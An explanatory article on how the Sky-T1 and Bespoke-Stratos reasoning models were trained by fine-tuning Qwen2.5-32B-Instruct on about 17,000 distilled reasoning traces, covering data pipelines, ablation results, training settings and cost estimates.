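# Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos: training o1-style reasoning models on about 17,000 examples

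## Reasoning models, distillation and the two projects

Sky-T1-32B-Preview and Bespoke-Stratos-32B are language models that small teams released in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which means they write out a long solution to a hard question, including false starts and checks, before they state an answer. NovaSky, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1. Bespoke Labs, a company that builds software for producing training data, released Bespoke-Stratos about twelve days later. Each team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that does not write such solutions, and trained it further on about 17,000 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The teams' announcements, *Sky-T1* and *Bespoke-Stratos*, report scores close to or above those of OpenAI's o1-preview on mathematics and programming tests.

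### o1-preview and its hidden reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. By 2022, researchers had found that a model solves more multi-step problems if it writes down intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought, and that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" could get a model to do this. Most of these chains were short and went directly from the question to an answer, right or wrong.

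OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's abilities to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to copy. The trained model wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, in which it broke hard steps into simpler ones, corrected mistakes and changed course when an approach failed. On the 2024 papers of a hard American school mathematics exam, with one attempt at each question, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o answered 9.3% correctly, o1-preview 44.6%, and the still unreleased o1 74.4%. Accuracy rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the amount of computing the model used on each question.

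Researchers now call this kind of text a long chain of thought. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper on Sky-T1, lists reflection, backtracking and self-validation as its distinguishing features. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of DeepSeek's own models was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides, isolated the inner root, squared again and arrived at a fourth-degree equation in x. It then broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait.", returned to the original equation and began to work through the steps again.

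OpenAI did not let users read o1-preview's chains of thought and instead showed them a summary written by a model. It gave several reasons. It wanted to leave the raw text untouched by training for good behaviour, so that staff might one day monitor it for signs of manipulation, and it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage. OpenAI had not published its training method in a form that others could repeat, and outsiders could not copy the model's way of working from its output without the full text, including wrong turns and recoveries. For this reason, Min, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, decided against using o1 as a source of training examples.

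### Imitation and reinforcement learning

There are two main ways to get a model to write long chains of thought, and the much simpler one is imitation, through supervised fine-tuning. This method trains an already trained model further on a set of examples, each a question with a written answer. At every position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the loss is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is small. The training program then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. After a few passes through the examples, the model produces similar text for new questions. The loss measures only how closely the model matches the example answers, not whether they are correct, so the examples need to be good.

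Distillation trains a model, called the student, on examples written by a stronger model, called the teacher. The practice was common well before o1. Li and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, a chat model that gained good conversational ability at low cost by training on ChatGPT's answers. When reasoning is distilled, each example is a reasoning trace, which is a complete long chain of thought with its final answer. Guo and colleagues argue that human-written solutions are a poor substitute because they often leave out the reflection and checking that the student is supposed to learn.

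Somebody has to make the teacher first, however. Guo and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so with reinforcement learning and published the recipe. Their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, got no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them by fixed rules: it compared a mathematical answer with the known one, or ran code against test cases, and gave a further reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The training program then computed an "advantage" for every attempt:

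advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the required format. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

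No rule in this scheme rewards self-checking or length, but both increased during training, and accuracy on the 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts by a 671-billion-parameter model. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on 17,000 finished traces takes far less computation.

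R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which is a drawback in a model used to train others. DeepSeek therefore trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages that combined imitation of examples with reinforcement learning. It began with fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language, then supervised fine-tuning that drew on rejection sampling (generating many traces and discarding those that fail a check), and finally more reinforcement learning.

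Both routes depend heavily on what the starting model can already do. Guo and colleagues point out that their base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which let it generate plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to choose among. For imitation, Min and colleagues guess that a capable model can already plan, verify and correct as separate steps, and needs demonstrations mainly to learn to combine these steps in one long answer. If they are right, it is less surprising that a few thousand examples have a large effect.

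### Teachers with readable traces

The first suitable teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team released in November 2024 under the permissive Apache 2 licence. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, considered it clearly influenced by o1. Anyone could download it, run it and read its whole chain of thought. Alibaba published no research paper with it, according to ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024), but distillation uses only the teacher's output, so it was possible without knowing how QwQ had been trained.

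DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, followed on 20 January 2025. Its legal position was unusually clear because DeepSeek (2025) released the code and weights under the MIT licence and expressly allowed customers to fine-tune other models on the output of its paid service. By contrast, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) cited OpenAI's terms in *O1 Replication Journey* as their reason for limiting their own distillation of o1 to research purposes and not disclosing it in full.

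That work was one of two immediate forerunners. In November 2024, in the second part of their series, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on tens of thousands of long solutions elicited from OpenAI's models. It solved 13 of 30 exam questions, only one more than o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) adds that the teacher was o1-mini, which itself beats o1-preview on this exam. The teacher solved 21 of the 30 questions, well ahead of the student. Huang and colleagues warned that a distilled model's performance is limited by its teacher's.

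The other forerunner was STILL-2, which Min and colleagues at Renmin University of China and the research institute BAAI described in December 2024. They had first tried using a scoring model to search through many possible solutions, but found this slow and hard to apply across subjects. When models with readable reasoning appeared, they turned to distillation from QwQ and an early preview of R1. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 3,900 reasoning traces, and the resulting model approached the performance of some commercial systems.

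### The two projects

NovaSky is part of Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, where Tyler Griggs, a co-lead of the team, was a doctoral student. The cloud companies Lambda Labs and Anyscale provided computing support. The team released Sky-T1-32B-Preview on 10 January 2025, according to the news list in its code repository, *SkyThought* (2025). NovaSky claimed that the model performed on par with o1-preview on popular reasoning and coding benchmarks and had cost less than $450 to train. The team published the weights, the 17,000 examples, the training log and the code for data preparation, training and evaluation. It considered its work an advance over STILL-2 and the *Journey* work in openness and in coding, because it regarded both earlier projects as limited to mathematics.

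Bespoke Labs reused NovaSky's data pipeline with R1 in place of QwQ. The citation note in its announcement is dated 22 January 2025, two days after R1's release. Bespoke Labs claimed that its 32-billion-parameter model beat both Sky-T1 and o1-preview in mathematics and code. It also claimed that the model nearly matched DeepSeek's own R1 distillation of the same size, despite training on 47 times fewer examples. The company released the dataset, the 32-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, and referred readers to NovaSky's repository for the training and evaluation code.

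Both teams measured their models against o1-preview, which was already ageing. In OpenAI's announcement, the full o1 scored thirty points higher than o1-preview on the mathematics exam, and R1 scored 79.8% on it in January 2025. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview from its API and marked o1 as deprecated. Matching o1-preview therefore means matching a model from September 2024, which was behind the best models of January 2025 and is very far behind today's.

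### The four benchmarks

Both announcements rest mainly on the same four sets of questions.

- AIME 2024 is that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying round for the US Mathematical Olympiad. Its two papers have 15 questions each, 30 in all, and every answer is a single number. One question more or less moves a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.
- MATH500 consists of 500 questions from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems that are on the whole easier than those of AIME. In September 2024 OpenAI already considered MATH useless for telling the leading models apart, because they all did so well on it.
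- LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems in three grades: easy, medium and hard. The model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes the tests. Some reports give a score for each grade and others a weighted average. The collection also grows over time, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same problems: Bespoke Labs used version 2, while Guo and colleagues took problems from August 2024 to January 2025.
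- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, hard enough that OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to provide a human score. It is the only one of the four that depends much on scientific knowledge, which a student is unlikely to gain from traces that deal almost entirely with mathematics and code.

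## Making the 17,000 examples

Each training example consists of a standing instruction to think at length, a question and a reasoning trace. Bespoke Labs reused NovaSky's pipeline with R1 as the teacher, but dropped one step and replaced part of another. The announcements describe the pipeline only briefly, but the code repository of *ThinkPO* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later project that trained on Bespoke Labs' data, includes a copy of NovaSky's scripts and instructions.

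### Choosing the questions

Both teams needed questions with known answers so that they could check the traces. For mathematics, they used three parts of NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems with solutions: those from the American contests AMC and AIME, those from MATH, and olympiad problems. For coding, they used APPS and TACO, two collections of programming problems with test cases. They added about 1,000 science questions and puzzles from the STILL-2 dataset.

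NovaSky filtered the mathematics problems by difficulty. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, rated each one on a scale used by the problem-solving site AoPS. According to Li and colleagues, NovaSky kept MATH problems above level 3, olympiad problems above level 8, and all AMC and AIME problems from earlier years, excluding AIME 2024. Some AMC papers are for younger pupils, so easy questions got in too, such as one in Bespoke Labs' dataset about what percentage of a softball player's 35 hits were singles.

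Li and colleagues preferred hard problems because the STILL-2 results suggested that hard problems help. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) later provided better evidence in *OpenThoughts*, a project that began with Bespoke Labs' dataset and included some of the company's staff. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. In most of them, they changed one step of the pipeline, built a dataset of 31,600 examples, trained a 7-billion-parameter student on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight benchmarks. The best filter for code kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, and the best filter for mathematics kept those to which a model wrote the longest responses. Compared with choosing questions at random, these filters improved results by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code.

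The published example counts differ slightly. NovaSky lists 10,000 mathematics examples, 5,000 coding examples and 1,000 on science and puzzles, a total of 16,000. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke Stratos Data Generation* (2025) gives more detailed figures for the company's own set: 10,500 from NuminaMath, about 2,500 from APPS, 3,000 from TACO and 1,000 from STILL-2. These add up to 17,000, but *Reasoning datasets*, a list on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives 16,700 rows. Rounding probably explains these gaps. Sky-T1's composition is less certain. Its model card, NovaSky's *Sky-T1-32B-Preview* (2025), lists 17,000 mathematics and coding examples plus the STILL-2 science portion. Li and colleagues count 12,000 in mathematics and 5,000 in coding and do not mention science.

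### Writing and reformatting the traces

One of Li and colleagues' example questions illustrates the next step. For how many integers n is the following expression a real number, with logarithms to base 10?

√((log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3))

If x = log n, the fraction under the root is x(2 − x)/(x − 3). It is zero or positive at n = 1 and for every n from 100 to 999, so the answer is 901.

In NovaSky's pipeline, QwQ would write one solution to this question in at most 16,384 tokens. The limit cut off longer attempts, and an attempt with no answer would normally fail the later check, so the problems that remained tended to be ones QwQ could solve at moderate length. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the trace in a fixed format inspired by STILL-2, with the exploratory reasoning between one pair of markers and a clean solution between another. Li and colleagues print a solution to the logarithm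 question in this format. The exploratory part tests each range of n in turn, repeatedly reconsiders whether to count n = 100 separately, arrives at 901 and checks it again. The clean part sets out the same argument in four numbered steps.

NovaSky had GPT-4o-mini rewrite QwQ's traces mainly to make the answers easy to find. QwQ sometimes put its program in the middle of the text, but the checking script treated the last block of code as the answer. On APPS, NovaSky measured an accuracy of about 25% for the raw traces and over 90% after rewriting. If GPT-4o-mini only moved the programs, about two thirds of the traces contained a correct program that the script had missed. However, the check ran on the rewritten text, so it would also have passed a trace in which GPT-4o-mini had corrected a mistake.

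Bespoke Labs skipped this step because it found R1's traces coherent and regular enough to use unedited. It generated all of them in an hour and a half with its own data-generation software. For the logarithm question, a Bespoke-Stratos student would therefore learn from R1's original text, while a Sky-T1 student would learn from QwQ's text as edited by GPT-4o-mini.

### Checking the answers

The next step was rejection sampling. For coding problems, both teams ran each program against the test cases and discarded the trace if the program failed. For mathematics, NovaSky's script extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one, so a solution to the logarithm question had to give 901 as its final answer.

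Extraction is difficult because a model can write the same answer in many ways. The script searched for patterns of characters and used SymPy, an algebra library, to compare expressions. Bespoke Labs found that the script often failed to extract the right answer and so discarded correct solutions. When the company had GPT-4o-mini judge the mathematics solutions instead, the share it kept rose from 25% to 73%.

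If these are shares of all the traces that R1 generated, 10,000 accepted examples require 40,000 traces at the lower rate and about 13,700 at the higher one. Bespoke Labs does not make this clear, and the percentages could be shares of the correct solutions only. If so, and if R1 solved 80% of the problems, the two figures would be 50,000 and about 17,100. Either way, the better check cut the number of traces needed by almost two thirds. Bespoke Labs does not report how often GPT-4o-mini accepted wrong solutions.

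It is doubtful whether the check improved the students. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, selected 31,600 of them in several ways, and trained a student on each selection. Students trained on a random half averaged 41.6% across the eight benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for those trained on answers that a GPT model had verified and 41.9% for those trained on all 63,200. Results for code and science were similar, and the team dropped answer filtering from its final recipe. These students were small and had more examples than Sky-T1, but an experiment by Li and colleagues on the 32-billion-parameter model, described below, supports the same conclusion.

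### Mixing mathematics and code

NovaSky chose its mixture by trial and error. Training a first version on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 43.3%. After the team added coding traces from APPS, the score fell to 36.7%. It returned to 43.3% when they added harder problems from NuminaMath and TACO. NovaSky hypothesizes that mathematics and coding call for different kinds of reasoning, because a model that writes code often simulates test inputs or traces a program's execution, while mathematical reasoning is more direct.

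These scores correspond to 13, 11 and 13 correct answers out of 30, and a difference of two questions could easily be chance. The last step also changed more than the balance between subjects. One script in the *ThinkPO* copy merges the non-coding part of the STILL-2 data with about 5,000 APPS traces into a file labelled "9k". If that was the middle version, the final dataset was nearly twice as large.

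Guha and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter students on code questions from the two best sources. These students averaged 54.7% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for the model they started from, which does not suggest that code traces harm mathematics. Code examples might still do less good than mathematics examples would in their place. Guha and colleagues also found that variety within a subject can lower scores. When they drew the same number of code questions from 16 sources instead of the best two, the overall average fell from 41.3% to 36.4%, far more than the standard error of 0.4 points.

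### What the student needs from a trace

Li and colleagues tested which features of a trace matter. They took 4,618 of QwQ's mathematics traces, all with correct final answers, damaged them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version with the same settings. For one comparison, they used a similar number of traces with wrong final answers.

In some versions, Li and colleagues damaged the content of the steps by replacing digits with random ones or removing sentences containing phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". In others, they damaged the order. They used another language model to divide each trace into steps wherever the reasoning included a check or changed course, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. They left the clean solution at the end untouched in these versions. The scores below are averages over MATH500,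 AIME 2024, the 2023 AMC and OlympiadBench.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All "Wait"-type sentences removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits randomised | 2.7% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1% |
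| 100% of steps deleted | 49.5% |
| 33% of steps replaced | 63.7% |
| 100% of steps replaced | 44.5% |

(Li and colleagues print 56.7% for the model without additional training, but its four scores average 54.2%, which is also the figure they use elsewhere in the paper.)

In a paper subtitled "Structure, not content, is what matters!", the researchers concluded that a student learns the structure of long reasoning and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The students' output gives some support to this. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on replaced steps would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The students had learned to write at length and use the vocabulary of self-correction, but not to correct themselves.

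The slogan is wrong as a general statement, though. When every digit is random, the average falls to 2.7%, far below that of any student trained on disordered steps, so content clearly matters. The training loss may explain why replacing 70% of digits is so different from replacing all of them. If a script replaces 70% of digits with random ones, the original digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus the replacements that happen to match), while each of the nine other digits appears 7% of the time. The right digit is still the best guess, and the student can learn it. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the student can't learn which is right. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, their 70% condition made the content noisy without removing it. The traces with wrong final answers are also a mild test of whether content matters, since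 many of their steps may be correct.

The amount of damage matters for structure too. With a third of the steps shuffled or replaced, students scored about as well as those trained on wrong answers. Small differences in the table mean little. Removing 20% of the "Wait"-type sentences gave 62.3% and removing 50% gave 65.9%, though there is no obvious reason why removing fewer should do more harm. The 3.2-point gap between students trained on right and wrong answers is no larger than this difference. The study supports the narrower claim that a student tolerates many local errors as long as most steps still follow from the ones before. The conference version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), no longer has the slogan in its title, and its discussion of randomised digits stops at 70%.

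Li and colleagues also compared long traces with short ones by training the same model on the short solutions that come with NuminaMath. It got worse on all four tests. MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4% and AIME from 16.7% to 13.3%, whereas the long traces raised them to 89.2% and 40.0%. The model trained on long traces wrote an average of 15,902 tokens per AIME question, up from 825. The short solutions differ from QwQ's in authorship and style as well as length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The dataset with all exploratory steps deleted comes closer, because its clean solutions are taken from the same long traces. Training on it also left the model worse than before.

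A short solution can leave out cases. The one Li and colleagues print for the logarithm question considers only a positive denominator. It derives that n must be both above 1,000 and at most 100, states that these conditions contradict each other, then drops the first and answers 100. The long solution tests every range separately and avoids the contradiction.

### How many examples

Li and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on between 4,000 and 64,000 of R1's traces. Training on 16,000 raised its average from 54.2% to 69.4%, and larger sets raised it further, so 17,000 was not a threshold. Adding more of QwQ's traces did not help. Models trained on 7,000 of them averaged 64.0% on the four mathematics tests, compared with 62.0% for models trained on 17,000, and coding scores were almost identical. Training on the 4,618 undamaged traces in the controlled study had worked at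 least as well as either.

Changing the teacher made more difference than those extra 10,000 traces. With 17,000 traces from R1 instead of QwQ, the mathematics average was 73.2%. Li and colleagues used Bespoke Labs' dataset for this run, so the exact questions and the formatting differed too, but the result fits Bespoke Labs' decision to change teachers.

But a stronger model is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues compared R1 with QwQ-32B, the full release of the preview model that NovaSky had used. R1 scored higher on several benchmarks, including by 23 points on one set of science problems. Yet models trained on QwQ-32B's answers averaged 1.9 points higher than those trained on R1's when the training questions were about code, and 2.6 points higher when they were about mathematics. Asking the teacher for up to 16 answers to the same question also worked about as well as finding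 more questions, which makes it much easier to build a large dataset.

Small students seem to need far more data. Bespoke Labs' own 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.3% on AIME 2024 when Guha and colleagues tested it. They trained three successors of the same size:

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% |
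| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% |

The datasets in these rows differ in more than size. The first step comes closest to isolating the effect of size, since OpenThinker-7B also learned from R1 and its questions came largely from the same sources. The second step added many new sources. In the last step, the dataset grew by only a fifth while the questions, filters and teacher all changed, so those changes probably account for most of the gain. When Guha and colleagues varied only the size, from 316 to 31,600 examples, scores rose steadily as the dataset grew.

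Extra data seems to help a 32-billion-parameter student model less than a 7-billion-parameter one. In Bespoke Labs' tests, DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on 800,000 examples, beat Bespoke's models by seven AIME questions at 7 billion parameters and by one at 32 billion. The smaller DeepSeek model also had the advantage of starting from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

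## Training the model and counting the cost

NovaSky's headline figure of $450 covers one training run. It excludes the costs of the traces, the earlier attempts, the staff, and the two large models the work depended on.

### The training run

NovaSky fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre graphics processors. It made three passes over the 17,000 traces and updated the parameters after every batch of 96, which gave about 177 updates per pass and 530 in all. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 0.00001. Bespoke Labs used the same number of passes, batch size and learning rate. Each of its eight processors worked through 12 traces, one at a time, before the training program combined the results into an update.

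This is a small amount of training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained its own 32-billion-parameter distilled model for two to three passes over 800,000 examples in batches of 64, which comes to between 25,000 and 37,500 updates.

Memory is the main reason even a short run needs several processors. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (which gives the direction of the update), and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and running averages. For 32.5 billion parameters, that is 520 gigabytes. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes, and the long traces also take up space. NovaSky used DeepSpeed, a program that can divide this data among the processors and move part of it to the machine's ordinary memory.

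NovaSky reports that training took 19 hours. The price follows directly:

8 processors × 19 hours = 152 GPU-hours

152 GPU-hours × $2.99 = $454

A GPU-hour is one processor rented for one hour. The rate of $2.99 comes from a later price list, Lambda's *On-Demand Cloud*, but it must have been almost the same in January 2025. That month, *Think Less, Achieve More* (Griggs, Cao and colleagues, 2025) priced 64 GPU-hours on Lambda's H100s at about $190, or $2.97 each. NovaSky's "less than $450" is therefore rounded down slightly, though its post also gives the figure as "~$450".

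Bespoke Labs' announcement does not give a training cost, but the company's description of the model lists a training time of 27 hours on eight H100s. At the same rate, those 216 GPU-hours would cost about $650. The model was trained with nearly the same number of updates as Sky-T1, so each update took longer. This may be because R1's traces were longer than QwQ's, but neither team explains the difference.

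### The size of the student

NovaSky first tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are cheaper to train and run, but found only modest improvements. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on APPS traces raised its LiveCodeBench score from 42.6% to 46.3%. The smaller models often repeated themselves, and NovaSky concluded that model size was important.

Bespoke Labs disagreed, reporting that its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 74.2% to 82.0% on MATH500 and from 10.0% to 20.0% on AIME 2024. The company suggested that better data might explain its success. However, the two teams' results differ less than their descriptions suggest. Bespoke's AIME gain amounts to three questions. On LiveCodeBench, its small model gained 4.2 points, from 31.9% to 36.1%, hardly more than the 3.7 points that NovaSky called slight, and its score on the hard problems fell from 3.3%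 to 1.6%.

Li and colleagues later trained eight models of different sizes and families on Bespoke Labs' 17,000 examples. Seven improved noticeably, though not all as much as the 32-billion-parameter model. NovaSky also returned to small models, and Cao, Liu and colleagues report in *Unlocking the Potential of Reinforcement Learning in Improving Reasoning Models* that their Sky-T1-7B had the best mathematics average among 7-billion-parameter models trained on fewer than 10,000 distilled examples. Small models can clearly learn from long reasoning traces, but fine-tuning alone on 17,000 examples improves them less than it improves larger ones.

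### Training fewer parameters

Li and colleagues also tested a cheaper training method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a "rank" of 64, B is 5,000 by 64 and A is 64 by 5,000, so together they contain 640,000 numbers, or 2.6% as many. LoRA saves a lot of memory because the program needs gradients and running averages only for the numbers in A and B. It saves less computation because every trace still has to pass through the whole model.

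LoRA came close to full fine-tuning. With 17,000 of QwQ's traces, it scored 0.7 to 1.7 points lower on MATH500, OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench, and the same on AIME. It scored 20 points higher on the 2023 AMC, but that test has only 40 questions, and the two methods tied on it with 7,000 traces.

Earlier research had found LoRA much worse than full fine-tuning at teaching a model new knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore take their result to suggest that the student learns how to organise its reasoning and acquires little new knowledge. The inference is plausible, though indirect. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) also found LoRA sufficient when they combined it with reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, getting results competitive with those of comparable models.

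### The rest of the project

Bespoke Labs paid $800 to generate the traces with R1, more than it spent on training. That is about 5 cents for each example in the final dataset. The company does not state whether the $800 includes the traces it discarded or the GPT-4o-mini calls that checked the mathematics. The traces and the final training run together cost about $1,450.

NovaSky does not give a price for QwQ's traces, but its follow-up project allows a rough estimate. Generating eight answers to each of 12,000 mathematics questions with Sky-T1, which is the same size as QwQ, cost Griggs and colleagues about $190. NovaSky reports that Sky-T1's answers on MATH500 averaged 2,124 tokens. If the answers to the 12,000 questions were of similar length, they totaled about 200 million tokens, at a little under $1 per million. At that rate, 50,000 attempts by QwQ averaging 5,000 tokens each would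 have cost about $230. The number of attempts and their average length are guesses, but the true cost was probably in the hundreds of dollars.

The price of the final run does not cover trial runs, such as the two earlier 32-billion-parameter versions that NovaSky trained while choosing its data mixture. If those versions used about 3,500 and 9,000 examples and the cost was proportional to the size of the dataset, they would have cost roughly $90 and $240. The price also excludes the experiments with smaller models, the benchmark tests, GPT-4o-mini's rewriting of the traces, and salaries. Even one researcher's pay for a week would probably exceed the price of the final run.

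NovaSky may have paid little or nothing for the processors, since Lambda Labs and Anyscale donated computing. The $450 is best read as a fair and useful estimate of what someone else would pay to repeat the last step with the published data and settings.

### What the teams inherited

Both projects started from a model that the Qwen team had already trained at great expense. A standard rule gives the approximate computation for this first stage of training, called pretraining. For each token, the program performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the update. Qwen gives the model's size as 32.5 billion parameters, and the team's training data came to about 18 trillion tokens:

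6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

To turn this into GPU-hours, one needs to know how much work a processor does in practice. Three comparisons give similar answers:

- DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining. At that rate, Qwen's model would have needed about 2.8 million GPU-hours.
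- Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, took about 6 million GPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Its rate implies 3.3 million.
- *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) equates 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations with about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which implies 3.0 million.

The chips in the first two comparisons are similar to the H100. Pretraining took about 20,000 times as many GPU-hours as the Sky-T1 run and would have cost between $6 million and $10 million at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. This estimate covers only a single successful run, without the later training that turned the raw model into Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

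The teacher models also cost money to train. The cost of QwQ is unknown, but DeepSeek has published figures for R1. It used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus another 5,000 GPU-hours to make fine-tuning data. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the base model, V3, for which DeepSeek reports a cost of $5.576 million at the same rate.

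Like NovaSky's $450, DeepSeek's V3 figure leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments, as the company acknowledges. Outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

| Cost | Sky-T1 | Bespoke-Stratos-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **The final run** | | |
| Training | $450 (reported) | $650 (estimated from reported hours) |
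| **The rest of the project** | | |
| Teacher's traces | Hundreds of dollars (estimated) | $800 (reported) |
| GPT-4o-mini calls | Unknown | Unknown |
| Earlier 32-billion-parameter runs | $330 for two (estimated) | Unknown |
| Other trials, evaluation, salaries | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Inherited** | | |
| Pretraining the base model | $6–10 million (estimated) | The same |
| Creating the teacher | Unknown (QwQ) | $294,000 for R1 and $5.6 million for V3 (reported) |

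### How much was already there

The inherited costs matter more because fine-tuning seems to build on ability the student already has, as an experiment by Li and colleagues suggests. Before any fine-tuning, they had models answer each question in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, 128 times. A perfect checker with access to the correct answers then picked the best attempt. After fine-tuning on 17,000 of R1's traces, the same models did about as well with a single attempt as they had before with the best of 2 to 16.

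If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A problem that the model solves one time in five therefore has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. The model can already produce the solution, but not reliably. Models that rarely found the answer before fine-tuning gained little from it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts each, and fine-tuning on the long traces improved it only marginally.

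But in practice, people don't have a perfect checker to pick the right answer from 16 attempts. The fine-tuned model has to settle on one answer by itself, which is a real improvement over producing the right one somewhere among 16. Some of the base model's successes may also have been lucky guesses that a checker of final answers would accept. The two approaches do generate similar amounts of text. In a related run by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on QwQ's traces increased the average OlympiadBench answer from 1,275 tokens to 8,616, enough for about seven of the original attempts. A reasonable interpretation is that fine-tuning taught the model to make several attempts within one answer and choose among them, using skills it mostly had already.

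This makes the $450 misleading as the price of creating a reasoning model. NovaSky's title encourages that interpretation by inviting readers to train their "own O1 preview model within $450". But a university group that can download Qwen's model for free has no reason to count Alibaba's spending as its own. It needs to know the marginal cost, which is the extra money required to turn existing models into the one it wants. Both projects were very cheap by that measure, even if trial runs and mistakes multiplied the bill several times. The low price depends on other organisations continuing to pay for new base models and teacher models, and to release them.

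### The cost of long answers

A reasoning model also costs more to use because its answers are longer. In Li and colleagues' comparison of long and short traces, training on the long ones made the average AIME answer about 19 times as long. NovaSky reports a smaller increase for the released Sky-T1, from 970 tokens to 6,881, though the models differ and the test settings may too.

The follow-up project implies a rate of just under $1 per million tokens. At that rate, Sky-T1's extra 5,900 tokens per question cost about half a cent, and after roughly 80,000 questions they would have cost as much as the training run. The true number of questions is probably lower, because long answers are slower to generate per token than the answers that rate is based on.

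Much of the added length is unnecessary. When asked for the sum of 1 and 1, Sky-T1 wrote more than 1,000 tokens and changed course or rechecked itself more than ten times. Griggs and colleagues tried to reduce this with Sky-T1-32B-Flash, released on 23 January 2025. They used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. From eight answers to each question, they chose the shortest correct one as the better and the longest correct one as the worse. They also cut the better mathematics answers down to the first correct solution and one more.

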